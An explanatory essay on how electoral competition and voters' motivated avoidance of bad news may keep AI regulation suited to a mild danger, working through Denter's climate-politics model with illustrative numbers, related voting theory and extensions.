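# Electoral competition and AI regulation when voters avoid believing in severe harm

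## The question and the ideas it rests on

In electoral competition, candidates try to win office by offering policies that voters prefer. This shapes the regulation of dangerous technologies, because legislators who want to keep their seats must defend their rules to voters who have their own views of the danger. With artificial intelligence (AI), voters are judging harms that are still uncertain.

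Can competition for votes keep AI regulation suited to a small danger, even if the candidates know that the danger is large? *Motivated Reasoning and the Political Economy of Climate Change Inaction* (Denter, 2025) models this outcome in climate politics. Voters ignore bad news to protect their peace of mind, and both candidates campaign on the policy suited to a mild problem. Applying the argument to AI is an inference that could fail at several points.

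### Regulating for a mild danger

Denter reduces the truth to two possible states, a mild one in which the danger is small and a severe one in which it is large. The mild policy is best in the mild state, and the strict policy is best in the severe state. For AI, the mild policy might be a duty to publish safety tests and report accidents, and the strict policy might be a ban on releasing the most capable systems without government approval. People can reasonably disagree about which real laws count as mild or strict.

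Regulation is calibrated to a mild view of risk when it is what a sensible legislature would choose if it were confident that the danger was small. This can include quite a lot of regulation. If the danger is in fact small, this policy is the right one, and a stricter policy would needlessly hold back useful products. Two parties both promising light rules for AI therefore does not prove that anything is wrong, since well-informed candidates would make the same promises if the danger were small.

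When nobody is sure of the state, the better policy depends on how bad each mistake would be. Let the loss from a needless strict policy be 1, and let β, the avoidable loss, be the further harm that follows if the state is severe and the government has chosen the mild policy. A voter who gives severe harm a probability π expects to lose 1 − π from the strict policy and β × π from the mild one. The strict policy is better once π exceeds 1/(1 + β), which is 25% if β is 3 and 10% if β is 9. Strict rules can therefore be worth having even when severe harm is unlikely. The unavoidable loss Δ, the harm that would occur even under the strict policy, does not affect this comparison because the voter suffers it either way, but it does make the severe state more unpleasant to believe in.

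### Why two candidates tend to offer the same policy

Economists usually start from the Hotelling–Downs model, named after Harold Hotelling and Anthony Downs. The model places policies on a line from the lightest possible regulation, at 0, to the strictest, at 1. Voters are spread evenly along the line, and each votes for the nearer candidate. If one candidate stands at 0.3 and the other at 0.6, the boundary between their supporters is halfway, at 0.45, so the first candidate gets 45% of the vote. If that candidate moves to 0.55, the boundary shifts to 0.575 and their share rises to 57.5%. The rival can then win votes back by moving closer to the middle too. The only stable outcome, in which neither candidate can gain by moving, is for both to stand at 0.5. This is the position of the median voter, who has as many voters on one side as on the other.

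When there are only two policies, the one the majority prefers beats the other, so both candidates do best to offer it, and each then wins with probability one half. A candidate's private knowledge of the danger does not affect this calculation. An office-motivated candidate, one who cares only about winning, will act on that knowledge only if voters reward it.

Real candidates do not converge so closely. In *Costly Voting in the Hotelling–Downs Model*, Wolf and Meir (2026) cite studies of the US House and Senate that find systematic departures from the median, and evidence that members of Congress tend to take more extreme positions than their constituents. They attribute this to turnout. If voting takes effort, people who see little difference between the candidates stay at home, and a candidate who moves to the middle loses supporters at the edge. In one version of their model, the candidates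 settle at the first and third quartiles of the electorate, with a quarter of voters further out on each side. The candidates move apart because turnout responds strongly to the gap between their platforms, and low turnout alone does not have this effect.

The two parties therefore probably won't adopt identical platforms on AI. But it may still be true that neither party gains by promising rules much stricter than its potential voters think the danger justifies.

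### How a majority can be right

The outcome then depends on what voters believe. Suppose β = 3, which makes the threshold 25%, and voters initially give severe harm a probability of 20%. Denter writes this initial probability, their prior, as *q*. Each voter then receives a signal, which is evidence about the danger but may be misleading. Say a voter gets an alarming report with a probability of 60% if the state is severe and 20% if it is mild.

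In 1,000 cases of this kind, the danger would be severe in 200, and 120 of those would produce an alarming report. It would be mild in the other 800, and 160 of those would produce an alarming report anyway. Of the 280 alarming reports, 120 are right, so a voter who sees one should raise their belief that the danger is severe from 20% to about 43%. A voter who sees none should lower it to 80 in 720, or about 11%. A Bayesian voter does this, changing their belief exactly as much as the evidence warrants. Their average belief across all 1,000 cases is still 20%, so they cannot expect the evidence to lower their belief on average.

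Individually, these voters are not very reliable. In the severe state, four in ten see no alarming report and vote for the wrong policy. But if the electorate is large and voters' signals are independent, about six in ten vote for the strict policy, and it wins. In the mild state, about eight in ten vote for the mild policy, and it wins.

The Marquis de Condorcet proved a general result of this kind in 1785. *Jury Theorems*, Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, compares the votes to independent tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of 11 voters is right about 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98%.

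Independence is a demanding condition, though. A secret ballot stops voters from copying one another's votes, but they still read the same news and share many of the same assumptions, so they tend to be wrong together. If every voter relied on a single source that was wrong four times in ten, the electorate would be wrong four times in ten, however large it was. For this sort of reason, Dietrich and Spiekermann reject the idea that huge groups are infallible and find it more plausible that larger groups do better than smaller ones. Denter sets the problem aside by assuming that a majority of Bayesian voters would pick the right policy if the candidates offered both, so poor information cannot explain why the candidates in the model neglect a severe danger.

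### Comfortable beliefs

People sometimes avoid information, which standard economic theory doesn't predict, since a person can always ignore what is of no use. *Mindful Economics* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2016) surveys the evidence. Some people at risk of Huntington's disease refuse a free and accurate test, and investors look up the value of their portfolios more often on days when the market is up.

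Part of the explanation is anticipatory utility, the pleasure or distress a person feels now from expecting a good or bad future. A person who plays down bad news feels better but makes worse decisions than if they had taken it at face value and lived with the dread, perhaps for years. A motivated belief is one that a person holds partly because it is comfortable, not only because the evidence supports it.

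People who hold such beliefs respond more to good news than to bad news. In one study that Bénabou and Tirole describe, researchers asked college students what they expected to earn and then told them what people actually earned on average. Students raised the forecast of their own income by $347 for every $1,000 by which they had underestimated the average, but cut it by only $159 for every $1,000 by which they had overestimated it.

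Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, tested the role of fear more directly. Across five experiments, 1,714 participants were worse at identifying patterns associated with a possible electric shock or loss of money than patterns that were not. The effect disappeared when participants stood to gain money, so general optimism does not explain it well. It was stronger when the patterns were ambiguous, and paying people more for accuracy helped only when extra effort could make the pattern clearer. Identifying patterns is very different from judging AI policy, but if ambiguity encourages wishful thinking, the uncertain evidence about AI's worst harms should encourage it too.

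### From hazardous jobs to elections

George Akerlof and William Dickens linked comforting beliefs to safety regulation in their 1982 paper *The Economic Consequences of Cognitive Dissonance*. Cognitive dissonance is the psychologist Leon Festinger's theory of the discomfort that can follow a choice. In a summary by the Foundation for Economic Education (FEE), workers accept hazardous jobs because the pay is better, then convince themselves that the jobs are not hazardous and so don't buy the available safety equipment. Akerlof and Dickens saw this as a case for safety legislation, since the law can require protection that workers have convinced themselves they don't need.

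Some evidence about actual workers contradicts the story. The economist W. Kip Viscusi, writing for Econlib, cites a survey of 496 workers in which 24% of those in the safest industries considered their jobs dangerous, compared with 100% in the most dangerous, such as logging. But loggers see their colleagues get hurt, while people get fewer reminders of rare disasters. *Adaptive Responses to Chemical Labeling*, a 1984 study of workers' beliefs about risk, mentions that American consumers had failed to buy flood insurance even with heavy federal subsidies. They may have been in denial, or they may not have known the odds.

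Voters also have less reason than workers to judge danger accurately. A worker who wrongly thinks a machine is safe may lose a hand, but a voter's mistaken belief that AI is safe will almost never change the result of an election, so it does that voter almost no harm. Bénabou and Tirole warn against relying too heavily on this argument, because people also use political opinions to show others, and themselves, who they are. For them the harder question is why voters' errors don't cancel out, since private illusions affect policy only if most of them lean in the same direction.

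Fear could push voters in the same direction, because nearly everyone would prefer the danger to be small. If the state is severe in the earlier example with the 25% threshold, a voter who discards the alarming report still puts the probability of severe harm at 20% and votes for the mild policy, without ever thinking severe harm impossible or even especially unlikely. If more than one in six of the voters who received an alarming report discard it, the strict policy loses its majority. The exact fraction depends on the numbers chosen here, but a little denial can change the result of a close vote when all of it favors the same policy.

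Denial may also spread. Bénabou and Tirole argue that when some people's refusal to face a problem makes it worse, facing it becomes more painful for everyone else. They expect this most where people share a fate they can't easily escape, and where the bad outcome is rare but terrible. Severe harm from AI might well fit that description, although they discuss this mechanism in organisations and financial markets.

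Akerlof and Dickens proposed using laws to protect people from the consequences of their comfortable beliefs, but those people also elect the legislators, who may therefore not pass such laws. Bénabou and Tirole expect politicians who want office to cater to voters who want rosy beliefs.

### Four reasons for not demanding strict rules

Weak demand for strict AI rules does not by itself show that voters are in denial. Suppose a company discloses that one of its AI systems behaved dangerously in a test, and four people then vote for a candidate with a mild policy.

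- The first never heard about the test, or could not follow what it meant. Clear information might change this person's vote.
- The second read about it and thinks severe harm quite possible, but votes on prices and health care. What is low here is salience, the weight an issue has in a person's vote. A poll in which AI ranks near the bottom of voters' concerns measures salience and leaves their beliefs about the danger open.
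- The third read about it, felt dread, and decided that the company was exaggerating. This is the motivated belief in Denter's model, and a more frightening disclosure might only harden it.
- The fourth dismissed it because the other party was making a fuss about it, or because accepting it would mean accepting regulation that this person's own party opposes.

Candidates face different incentives in each case. If most voters merely have other priorities, a candidate who knows that the danger is severe could propose strict rules and lose few votes. If voters don't believe in the danger and care about the cost of the rules, they will see the same proposal as a burden with no benefit.

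Fear and party allegiance are the hardest influences on belief to tell apart. Le Yaouanq (2018), in *A Model of Ideological Thinking*, reports that 78% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans accepted in 2013 that human activity was changing the climate. He also describes an experiment by Campbell and Kay in which conservatives read the same climate science but were more likely to accept human-caused climate change when the article proposed a free-market solution than when it proposed government regulation. Le Yaouanq, too, explains such results with anticipatory feelings. People find evidence unwelcome when it supports regulation they dislike or shows the costs of regulation they favour.

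The direction of the error helps somewhat to distinguish fear of the harm from dislike of the remedy. Fear should push people in every party towards believing in the mild state, whereas dislike of the remedy should make the two parties' voters diverge in their beliefs. If one party's voters accept the danger and want strict rules while the other's reject both, Denter's account is a poor fit. The two motives can still operate together. In Le Yaouanq's model, denial of a risk is strongest where regulation is least likely to pass, because people who expect no protection gain the most from believing that they do not need it.

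## The climate model: why both candidates offer the policy for mild harm

In Denter's model, too, voters' denial can depend on which policy they expect, but only when the harm that no policy can prevent is fairly small. When that harm is large, voters prefer to ignore bad news whatever policy they expect.

This section uses one set of numbers to explain the whole argument. Denter gives no numerical example, so these are illustrative numbers calculated from the formulas in the February 2025 version of the paper. Denter revised the paper again that November.

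### Two states and two policies

The danger is either mild or severe, and every voter starts out giving the severe state the same probability, *q*. Two candidates each promise a policy *p*, where *p* = 0 is the mild policy and *p* = 1 the strict one, and the winner has to keep the promise. Every voter then receives a payoff that depends on the policy and the true state:

- in the mild state, −*p*
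- in the severe state, −Δ − β|*p* − 1|

Δ is again the unavoidable loss and β the avoidable one. Suppose β = 3, as in the earlier example, and Δ = 2. If the danger is mild, voters get 0 under the mild policy and −1 under the strict one. If the danger is severe, they get −5 under the mild policy and −2 under the strict one.

Denter measures the model's other numbers relative to the cost of a needless strict policy, which makes some of the paper's vocabulary misleading. He calls severe climate change catastrophic when Δ is above 1, meaning that the unavoidable loss is larger than that cost. If needless rules would cost a country 1% of its income, an unavoidable loss of 2% would count as a catastrophe, though most people would reserve the word for much larger losses.

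Both candidates care only about winning, and both know the true state before they announce their policies. Voters don't know the state, but each gets a private signal about it, from the news or from direct experience, and then votes for whichever policy seems better given what they now believe.

As before, a voter prefers the strict policy once their belief in severe harm, π, exceeds 1/(1 + β), which is 25% when β is 3. Let *q* be 20%, so that voters start a little below the threshold. Denter assumes throughout the paper that they start below it, and a good deal depends on this assumption.

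### How Bayesian voters would choose

A signal is a number, *s*, which is positive for bad news and negative for good news. Signals follow a bell curve centred on +μ in the severe state and on −μ in the mild state, with the same spread, σ, in both. (The formula printed in the February 2025 version has this sign reversed, but the discussion beside it makes the intended sign clear.) Denter treats μ as a measure of how complex the issue is. When μ is small, the two curves almost coincide, and a signal reveals little about which state is true.

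A Bayesian voter multiplies the odds of severe harm by *e* to the power 2μ*s*/σ². If μ is 0.5 and σ is 1, the multiplier is *e* to the power *s*. A signal of +1 raises the voter's belief from 20% to about 40%, and a signal of −1 lowers it to about 8%.

The belief passes 25% when the signal is above roughly 0.29. About 58% of voters get a signal above that level in the severe state, and about 22% do in the mild state. The strict policy would therefore win only when the danger is severe. With these numbers, the model's assumption that Bayesian voters would pick the right policy holds only if μ is at least 0.38.

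Candidates facing Bayesian voters would have every reason to use what they know, and both would offer the right policy.

### Why voters ignore bad news

The voters in the model also care about how the future looks to them now. They can choose how informative to think their signal is, but they can't change the signal or read bad news as good. Formally, each voter replaces μ with any number from zero to infinity. A voter who chooses zero treats the signal as pure noise and stays at the prior, while one who chooses infinity treats even the faintest signal as proof.

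This number represents the familiar experience of finding one report unconvincing and another decisive, depending on which is more comfortable to believe. Voters don't literally choose it. In the basic model, this self-deception takes no effort, although Denter also considers versions in which it does.

A voter's anticipatory utility is the payoff they expect, given their belief about the danger, π, and their belief about the policy, κ, which is the probability they give to the government enacting the strict policy:

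AU = −κ[πΔ + (1 − π)] − (1 − κ)π(Δ + β)

The first part applies when the strict policy is coming, and the voter then loses Δ if the danger is severe and 1 if it is mild. The second part applies when the mild policy is coming, and the voter then loses Δ + β if the danger is severe and nothing if it is mild.

Now suppose the voter becomes slightly more convinced that the danger is severe. If the strict policy is coming, a loss of Δ becomes more likely and a loss of 1 less likely, so the outlook changes in proportion to 1 − Δ. If the mild policy is coming, a loss of Δ + β becomes more likely and a loss of nothing less likely, so the outlook worsens in proportion to Δ + β. Weighting the two cases by κ and 1 − κ gives the change in anticipatory utility for each unit of belief:

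κ(1 − Δ) − (1 − κ)(Δ + β) = κ(1 + β) − (β + Δ)

This is negative whenever κ is below

κ̃ = (β + Δ)/(1 + β)

Below κ̃, a voter feels better believing that severe harm is unlikely. Above it, the same voter feels better believing that it is certain.

When Δ = 2 and β = 3, κ̃ is 1.25. Since a probability can't exceed 1, every voter is below κ̃ and wants the lowest belief available. After good news, a voter can reach a belief of zero by treating the signal as proof, but after bad news the lowest option is to stay at the prior of 20% by treating the signal as noise.

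The table gives the anticipatory utility of a voter who has just received bad news, for two sizes of unavoidable loss.

| | Ignores the news (π = 0.2) | Accepts it as proof (π = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Δ = 2, sure of the strict policy | −1.2 | −2 |
| Δ = 2, sure of the mild policy | −1 | −5 |
| Δ = 0.5, sure of the strict policy | −0.9 | −0.5 |
| Δ = 0.5, sure of the mild policy | −0.7 | −3.5 |

Accepting the news feels better only when Δ is 0.5 and the voter is sure the strict policy is coming.

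With Δ = 2, the evidence makes voters less worried on average even when the danger is severe. In that case, about 69% of voters get bad news and still put the probability of severe harm at 20%, while the other 31% get good news and lower it to zero. The average belief therefore falls from 20% to about 14%, whereas a Bayesian electorate would have become more worried on average.

Every voter now puts the probability of severe harm at either 20% or zero. Both are below the 25% threshold for supporting the strict policy, so nobody votes for it in either state. The vote is unanimous only because the model gives everyone the same prior. In a real electorate, some people would start out more worried and support the strict policy, but it would still lose if most voters started below the threshold and handled evidence as the model's voters do.

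### What the candidates do with their knowledge

Since the mild policy would beat the strict one in either state, both candidates offer it, even if the danger is severe and both of them know it. (Proposition 1 in the February 2025 version says that a majority would vote for the strict policy here, but this is a slip, as the proof makes clear.)

Denter also checks whether candidates might choose their policies at random. A candidate would be willing to do so only if both policies had the same chance of winning. But the candidates know the state, so they know how many voters received each kind of signal and can work out the result. They would therefore be willing to randomise only if the vote were an exact tie in both states, and voters' behaviour in the model never produces one.

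When the danger is severe, the mild-policy equilibrium leaves voters with −5 instead of the −2 they could have had. The equilibrium is also hard to observe, because neither candidate offers the strict policy and so nobody sees that policy lose an election.

In the model, a candidate who knows the truth can't persuade voters by unexpectedly offering the strict policy, because Denter assumes that voters learn nothing about the danger from such a move. The model's result depends heavily on this assumption. Suppose instead that an unexpected strict platform raised the probability voters gave to severe harm from 20% to 26%, before they considered their own signals. By the model's formulas, voters with bad news would ignore that news and stay at 26%, which would now be enough for them to vote for the strict policy. The strict policy would get about 69% of the vote in the severe state and 31% in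 the mild one.

Only a candidate who knew that the danger was severe would then gain by departing from the mild policy. Voters would therefore have been right to take the platform as evidence of severe danger, and the mild-policy equilibrium would no longer hold.

Denter defends the assumption by arguing that some candidates may be ideologues, who offer the same policy in both states. If candidates who care only about winning always offer the mild policy, anyone who offers the strict one must be an ideologue, and voters learn nothing about the danger from the offer. This seems reasonable where voters are used to politicians who would demand strict rules whatever the evidence. It is weaker when the strict policy comes from a candidate nobody expected to favour regulation. Even then, frightened voters might find reasons to discount what the candidate says, as they do with other bad news, but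 the model does not include this possibility.

### When believing bad news is more comfortable

If Δ is 0.5 and the other numbers stay the same, the threshold κ̃ falls to 0.875. A voter who is confident enough that the strict policy is coming would now prefer to believe in severe harm. In the table, believing in it gives this voter −0.5, while ignoring it gives −0.9.

A voter who expects the strict policy is, strangely, more comfortable believing that the danger is severe. If the danger is mild, the policy brings no benefit and the voter loses 1, whereas if it is severe, the policy works and the voter loses only 0.5. Someone who has to pay for flood defences may similarly prefer to think that the river is dangerous. But the experiments by Engelmann and colleagues are about people failing to see threats, and they don't show that people will believe in a threat to feel that a sacrifice was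 worthwhile.

If voters do think this way, the efficient equilibrium becomes possible. When they expect the government to enact whichever policy fits the true state, a voter who completely believes bad news also expects the strict policy, which makes the belief comfortable. A voter with good news believes it completely and expects the mild policy and no loss. All of them vote according to their signals, so the strict policy would get about 69% of the vote in the severe state and 31% in the mild one. Voters are therefore correct to expect the right policy to win, and both candidates have to offer it because the wrong one would lose.

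These voters are no more objective than before. All of them are certain, and in either state 31% are certain of the wrong thing. The electorate chooses well because voters now exaggerate in both directions.

The mild-policy equilibrium still exists. If voters expect the mild policy whatever the truth, those with bad news get −0.7 from ignoring it and −3.5 from believing it, so they ignore it. The strict policy then gets no votes, and the candidates offer the mild one as expected. Both outcomes are stable, and the model doesn't determine which one a country will end up in. In a 2025 conference abstract, Denter describes voters' beliefs about policy as self-fulfilling.

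The paper's first version, from October 2024, has the plainest definition of trust in government. Trust is high when κ, the probability voters give to the strict policy, equals π, the probability they give to the danger that calls for it. So a voter who is sure that the government will impose strict rules whatever the evidence has as little trust as one who is sure that it never will. Politicians in the model can't break their promises, so a voter without trust is one who doubts that the election will produce the right policy.

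The trust required is very high. With Δ = 0.5, a voter who has bad news and thinks the strict policy 80% likely still feels better ignoring the news (−0.86) than believing it (−1.1). Even if the strict policy prevented all of the harm (Δ = 0), κ̃ would be 75%, and it approaches 100% as Δ approaches 1. Denter states in the main proposition that the efficient equilibrium also exists when Δ is exactly 1, but the proof shows that it does not.

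The model may even overstate how effective trust would be, because it has voters choose a belief about the danger while holding fixed their belief about the policy. Voters who trust the government should expect the strict policy less if they talk themselves out of the danger. Suppose they allow for this and Δ is 0.5. A voter with bad news gets a payoff of −0.5 from believing in severe harm and expecting the strict policy, and −0.74 from giving both a probability of 20%, so believing the news is still more comfortable. If Δ is 0.9, the payoffs are −0.9 and −0.82, and ignoring the news is more comfortable. With these numbers, the efficient equilibrium would need Δ to be below 0.8, not just below 1.

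### An electorate that starts out worried

All of this assumes that voters initially prefer the mild policy. Denter justifies this by saying that people realistically need some convincing before they support climate policies. Dropping the assumption changes the central result.

If Δ is again 2, where denial was strongest, but *q* is 30% instead of 20%, voters with bad news still ignore it. Their belief in severe harm stays at 30%, which is now above the 25% threshold, so they vote for the strict policy. Voters with good news lower theirs to zero and vote for the mild policy. The strict policy would win about 69% of the vote in the severe state and 31% in the mild state, so both candidates would offer the policy that fits the true state.

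These voters are in denial as much as the earlier ones were, but the belief they hold after ignoring bad news already justifies strict rules. A Bayesian electorate with the same prior would give the strict policy about 77% of the vote in the severe state, so denial lowers the policy's share by 8 points but doesn't change the winner.

The percentages are this report's calculations from the model, but the general result is in the paper's first version. Denter writes in the introduction that when unavoidable losses are large, an efficient equilibrium exists if voters prefer the strict policy given their prior beliefs. The abstract of the February 2025 version gives no such condition and states that there is always an equilibrium in which voters ignore bad news and politicians offer the mild policy. The conference abstract limits the claim to voters who think beforehand that severe climate change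 is unlikely.

The failure requires an electorate that doesn't yet think the strict policy is worth its drawbacks. This is different from thinking severe harm unlikely, because the probability at which voters favor the strict policy depends on how much harm it would prevent. If β is 9, voters who give severe harm a probability of 20% already want strict rules. If β is 0.5, the threshold is about 67%, so voters who think severe harm more likely than not can still choose the mild policy.

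A cheaper strict policy could therefore help. The other losses are measured in units of its needless cost, so halving that cost doubles both Δ and β. In the original example, Δ would rise from 2 to 4 and β from 3 to 6, lowering the voting threshold to about 14%. Voters who started at 20% would then be above the threshold, and the strict policy would win whenever the danger was severe, even though the unavoidable loss would be larger relative to the needless cost.

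A worried electorate can also make the opposite mistake. Suppose *q* is again 30%, Δ = 0.5, and everyone is sure that the strict policy is coming. Voters with good news would now rather not believe it, because they would then expect to pay for a policy they don't need. Believing the good news gives them −1, while ignoring it and staying at 30% gives them −0.85. They therefore ignore it and vote for the strict policy, which wins even if the danger is mild. Denter includes this case among the possible voting outcomes, but the assumption about the prior then rules it out in the full model.

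The model covers a single election and doesn't explain where voters' prior comes from. A simple extension would let voters carry their beliefs into the next election and receive a new signal before it. If Δ = 2 and their prior starts at 20%, no amount of evidence will persuade them that harm is severe, because they ignore all bad news and accept all good news.

Starting at 30% would help only for a while, because a voter who has once taken good news as proof stays at zero from then on. In the severe state, 69% of voters get bad news the first time, but only about 48% get it both times, so the strict policy loses its majority by the second election. Real people are surely less stubborn, and bad experiences can change even settled minds. Still, early concern about a danger may not last if voters keep treating reassuring news as conclusive.

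### Rhetoric and trust

Denter concludes that calling the harm catastrophic can backfire. Voters who trust the government can reach the efficient equilibrium if Δ is 0.5, but if campaigners persuade them that Δ is 2, that equilibrium disappears and the candidates offer the policy for mild harm.

This requires voters to accept what campaigners say about how bad severe climate change would be while rejecting evidence that it is happening. Voters could do both, much as most people agree that a nuclear war would be terrible without expecting one. But the formal model doesn't allow for campaigners' influence, because voters know Δ from the start and nothing anyone says can change it.

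As an example of such rhetoric, Denter quotes the activist group Extinction Rebellion on social collapse and mass extinction, and notes that since about 2019 Americans have increasingly searched Google for terms such as "climate crisis" and "climate emergency". Concern fell over roughly the same period. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who said they personally cared a great deal about climate change rose from 36% in 2016 to 44% in 2018, then dropped to 37% in 2023. The share who cared little or not at all fell from 26% to 22%, then rose to 27%.

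The model can explain these changes, as Denter says, but so can many other things. A pandemic and a surge in inflation came between the last two surveys, and either could have pushed climate change down people's list of worries. The question also measured how much people cared, which is closer to salience than to belief about the danger.

The advice to avoid catastrophic language also does not distinguish between unavoidable loss (Δ) and avoidable loss (β). Raising Δ makes bad news harder to accept, whereas raising β makes strict rules more worthwhile, so voters will support them at a lower belief in severe danger. In the original example, a severe danger met with the mild policy causes a total loss of 5, of which 3 is avoidable. If voters come to think that 4.5 of the 5 is avoidable, Δ falls to 0.5 and the voting threshold falls to about 18%. Voters who start at 20% are then above the threshold,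 and there is no longer an outcome in which the mild policy always wins.

This calculation isn't in the paper, but it fits the advice of the psychologists Smith and Mackie, whom Denter quotes. They argue that frightening messages work when they arouse moderate anxiety and include ways to avoid the harm. On this reading, campaigners can say that the harm would be enormous as long as they also persuade people that the strict policy would prevent most of it.

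That may not be true. If much of the harm is unavoidable, an accurate description will put Δ above 1, and campaigners could lower it only by misleading people. Denter acknowledges the delicate balance between telling voters the truth and not pushing them into denial. Softer language would not be enough anyway, because voters who expect the mild policy would still ignore bad news when Δ is 0.5.

The paper therefore also predicts that countries where people trust the government will do more about climate change. In a model with Bayesian voters, trust would make no difference, because people's beliefs about the climate would not depend on which policy they expected. Denter finds the predicted correlation in a small sample of 19 countries. But the correlation could also arise because people who think their government is competent expect it to spend the money from a carbon tax well, and so are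 more willing to pay one, whether or not they are in denial about the danger.

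## Changing the model's assumptions, and other models of informed candidates

Denter also considers candidates who care about the danger, voters who like one candidate more than the other, news that may be fake, and self-deception that takes effort. In all these versions Δ stays above 1, so voters would rather not believe bad news whatever policy they expect. The examples below keep the earlier numbers (β = 3, Δ = 2 and *q* = 20%).

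### Candidates who care about the danger

Suppose winning office is worth V to a candidate, who suffers the same loss from a bad policy as everyone else. Suppose also that the danger is severe and the rival has promised the strict policy. A candidate who makes the same promise wins half the time and gets V/2 − Δ on average. A candidate who offers the mild policy wins for certain, because voters are ignoring the bad news, and gets V − Δ − β. Matching the rival is at least as good if β is at least V/2. When β is 3, this holds as long as office is worth no more than 6, which is six times the cost of a needless strict policy.

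The mild-policy equilibrium still exists. If the rival has promised the mild policy, a candidate who switches to the strict one loses the election, and the rival enacts the mild policy anyway.

The table gives a candidate's average payoff in the severe state.

| Candidate's offer, rival's offer | V = 4 | V = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict, strict | 0 | 3 |
| Mild, strict | −1 | 5 |
| Strict, mild | −5 | −5 |
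| Mild, mild | −3 | 0 |

In both columns, the candidates would do better if both offered the strict policy than if both offered the mild one. When V is 4, each would offer the strict policy if confident that the other would too. When V is 10, each would gain by switching to the mild policy, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Denter doesn't draw this distinction, but it suggests that a deal between parties on AI could hold without outside enforcement only if politicians cared enough about the danger.

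Voters may also like one candidate more for personal qualities, such as competence or honesty. Political scientists call this a valence advantage. A voter who has ignored bad news expects −1.2 from the strict policy and −1 from the mild one, so they will accept the strict policy from a candidate whose personal qualities are worth at least an extra 0.2 to them. About 69% of voters are in this position in the severe state, so a small advantage lets the favorite win with the strict policy.

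But the favorite would also win with the mild policy, so a candidate who cares only about office has no reason to use this freedom. Denter finds that a candidate who also cares about policy, and has a large advantage, will always offer the right policy. Warnings about a severe danger should then come more often from popular politicians in safe seats than from those in close races.

### Dismissing bad news as fake

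In another version, each report has some chance of being fake, and voters choose how likely they think that is. They treat all bad news as fake and all good news as genuine. Good news no longer convinces them completely, so a signal of −1 lowers their belief to 8% instead of zero. But nobody's belief rises above 20%, and the mild policy still wins.

The true share of fake reports does not affect this result. Denter mentions ExxonMobil, which understood climate change well and played it down in public. In the model, that campaign would have wasted money, because voters would have ignored the bad news anyway. ExxonMobil presumably thought the campaign was worth the money. Perhaps ignoring evidence takes some effort, and doubtful reports make it easier.

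### When self-deception takes effort

Suppose that believing anything other than what the evidence warrants lowers a voter's utility by a fixed amount, γ. A voter who expects the mild policy will lose 5 if the danger is severe. If the evidence warrants believing that the danger is severe with probability π, ignoring the evidence brings relief of 5 × (π − 0.2), and the voter ignores it when this relief is greater than γ.

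| Strength of bad news (*s*) | Warranted belief | Relief from ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 23% | 0.17 |
| 1 | 40% | 1.02 |
| 2 | 65% | 2.24 |
| 3 | 83% | 3.17 |

If γ is 2, voters accept the two weaker signals and ignore the two stronger ones, because only the most alarming news is painful enough to be worth the effort of ignoring.

The strict policy now gets votes from people in the middle, whose evidence is strong enough to take them past the 25% threshold but not strong enough to be worth denying. The mild-policy equilibrium lasts as long as they are less than half of the electorate in the severe state. With μ = 0.5 and σ = 1, the limit on γ follows in four steps:

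1. As before, belief reaches 25% at a signal of ln(4/3), or about 0.288. In the severe state, 41.6% of voters get a signal below this level.
2. For the strict policy to get half the votes, the group in the middle has to extend up to the signal that 91.6% of voters fall below, which is about 1.878.
3. A signal of 1.878 warrants a belief of about 62%.
4. Ignoring it brings relief of 5 × (0.62 − 0.2), or about 2.1.

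The mild policy therefore keeps winning until the cost of self-deception reaches about 2.1. That is high, given that the worst possible loss is 5 and the most relief denial can bring is 4, by going from certainty back to 20%. When γ is 1, the strict policy gets only 27% of the vote, compared with 58% from a Bayesian electorate. The paper's printed formula for the belief in step 3 is correct only when β is 1. In general it should be *q* + γ/(β + Δ).

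Clearer evidence can even make things worse, because more voters then have evidence so alarming that they prefer to deny it. If μ doubles to 1 while γ stays at 2.1, the strict policy would get 28% of the vote from these voters, compared with 80% from a Bayesian electorate.

Trust may matter more in this version than Denter suggests. He describes the mild-policy equilibrium as the only one below the limit, but the proof considers only voters who expect the mild policy. If voters expect the policy that fits the true state, bad news is less painful because it also makes the strict policy more likely. The relief from ignoring bad news becomes (π − 0.2)(5 − 4π), which is at most about 1.1. The efficient equilibrium is therefore also possible when γ is between 1.1 and 2.1, even though Δ is 2.

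Denter also tries a cost that rises smoothly with the amount of distortion. The cost is (*c*/2)(μ̃ − μ)² for a voter who replaces μ with a larger number μ̃, and (*c*/2)[(μ/μ̃)(μ̃ − μ)]² for one who replaces it with a smaller number. Halving the informativeness of a signal therefore has the same cost as doubling it, and treating a signal as pure noise has an infinite cost.

People now play down moderately strong bad news the most. Weak bad news barely changes their belief, so they gain little by distorting it. Overwhelming evidence would still convince them even if they treated it as half or a quarter as informative as it is, so they mostly accept it.

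Denter proves that the mild-policy equilibrium survives if *c* is low enough, but doesn't give a figure. In the example, the limit is about 0.84. The median voter in the severe state gets a signal of 0.5, which warrants a belief of 29%, and has to lower this to 25% for the mild policy to win. When *c* is 0.84, doing so is barely worthwhile. At that value, halving a signal's informativeness costs only about 0.1, so the equilibrium is far more fragile than it was with a fixed cost. Voters with stronger evidence still distort it, but not enough to change their votes. For example, a signal of 2 warrants a belief of 65%, and a voter who lowers this to 35% still wants the strict policy.

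A campaigner would need to know which kind of cost people face. If it is fixed, a very alarming report may persuade fewer people than a moderate one. If it rises smoothly, more and better evidence should eventually persuade them. Le Yaouanq's model predicts something closer to the second pattern. Mixed evidence makes voters' beliefs diverge for a time, because they can dismiss the parts they dislike, but unequivocal evidence ends the disagreement.

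### Candidates who overstate what they know

In Denter's model, voters who see an unexpected platform learn nothing from it about the danger. In *Information Revelation and (Anti-)Pandering in Elections* (Kartik, Squintani and Tinn, 2012), voters have no evidence of their own and learn only from platforms, so candidates have the opposite temptation, to exaggerate.

Let 0 stand for the policy that voters initially expect to be best, with higher numbers for stricter policies. Each candidate has a private signal that is as reliable as the voters' initial expectation, so a candidate's best estimate of the right policy is halfway between 0 and the signal. If the signals are 6 and 3, honest candidates will offer 3 and 1.5. But voters who work out both signals from the platforms will average them with their initial expectation and get (0 + 6 + 3)/3 = 3, so the stricter candidate wins by offering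 the policy they now think is best.

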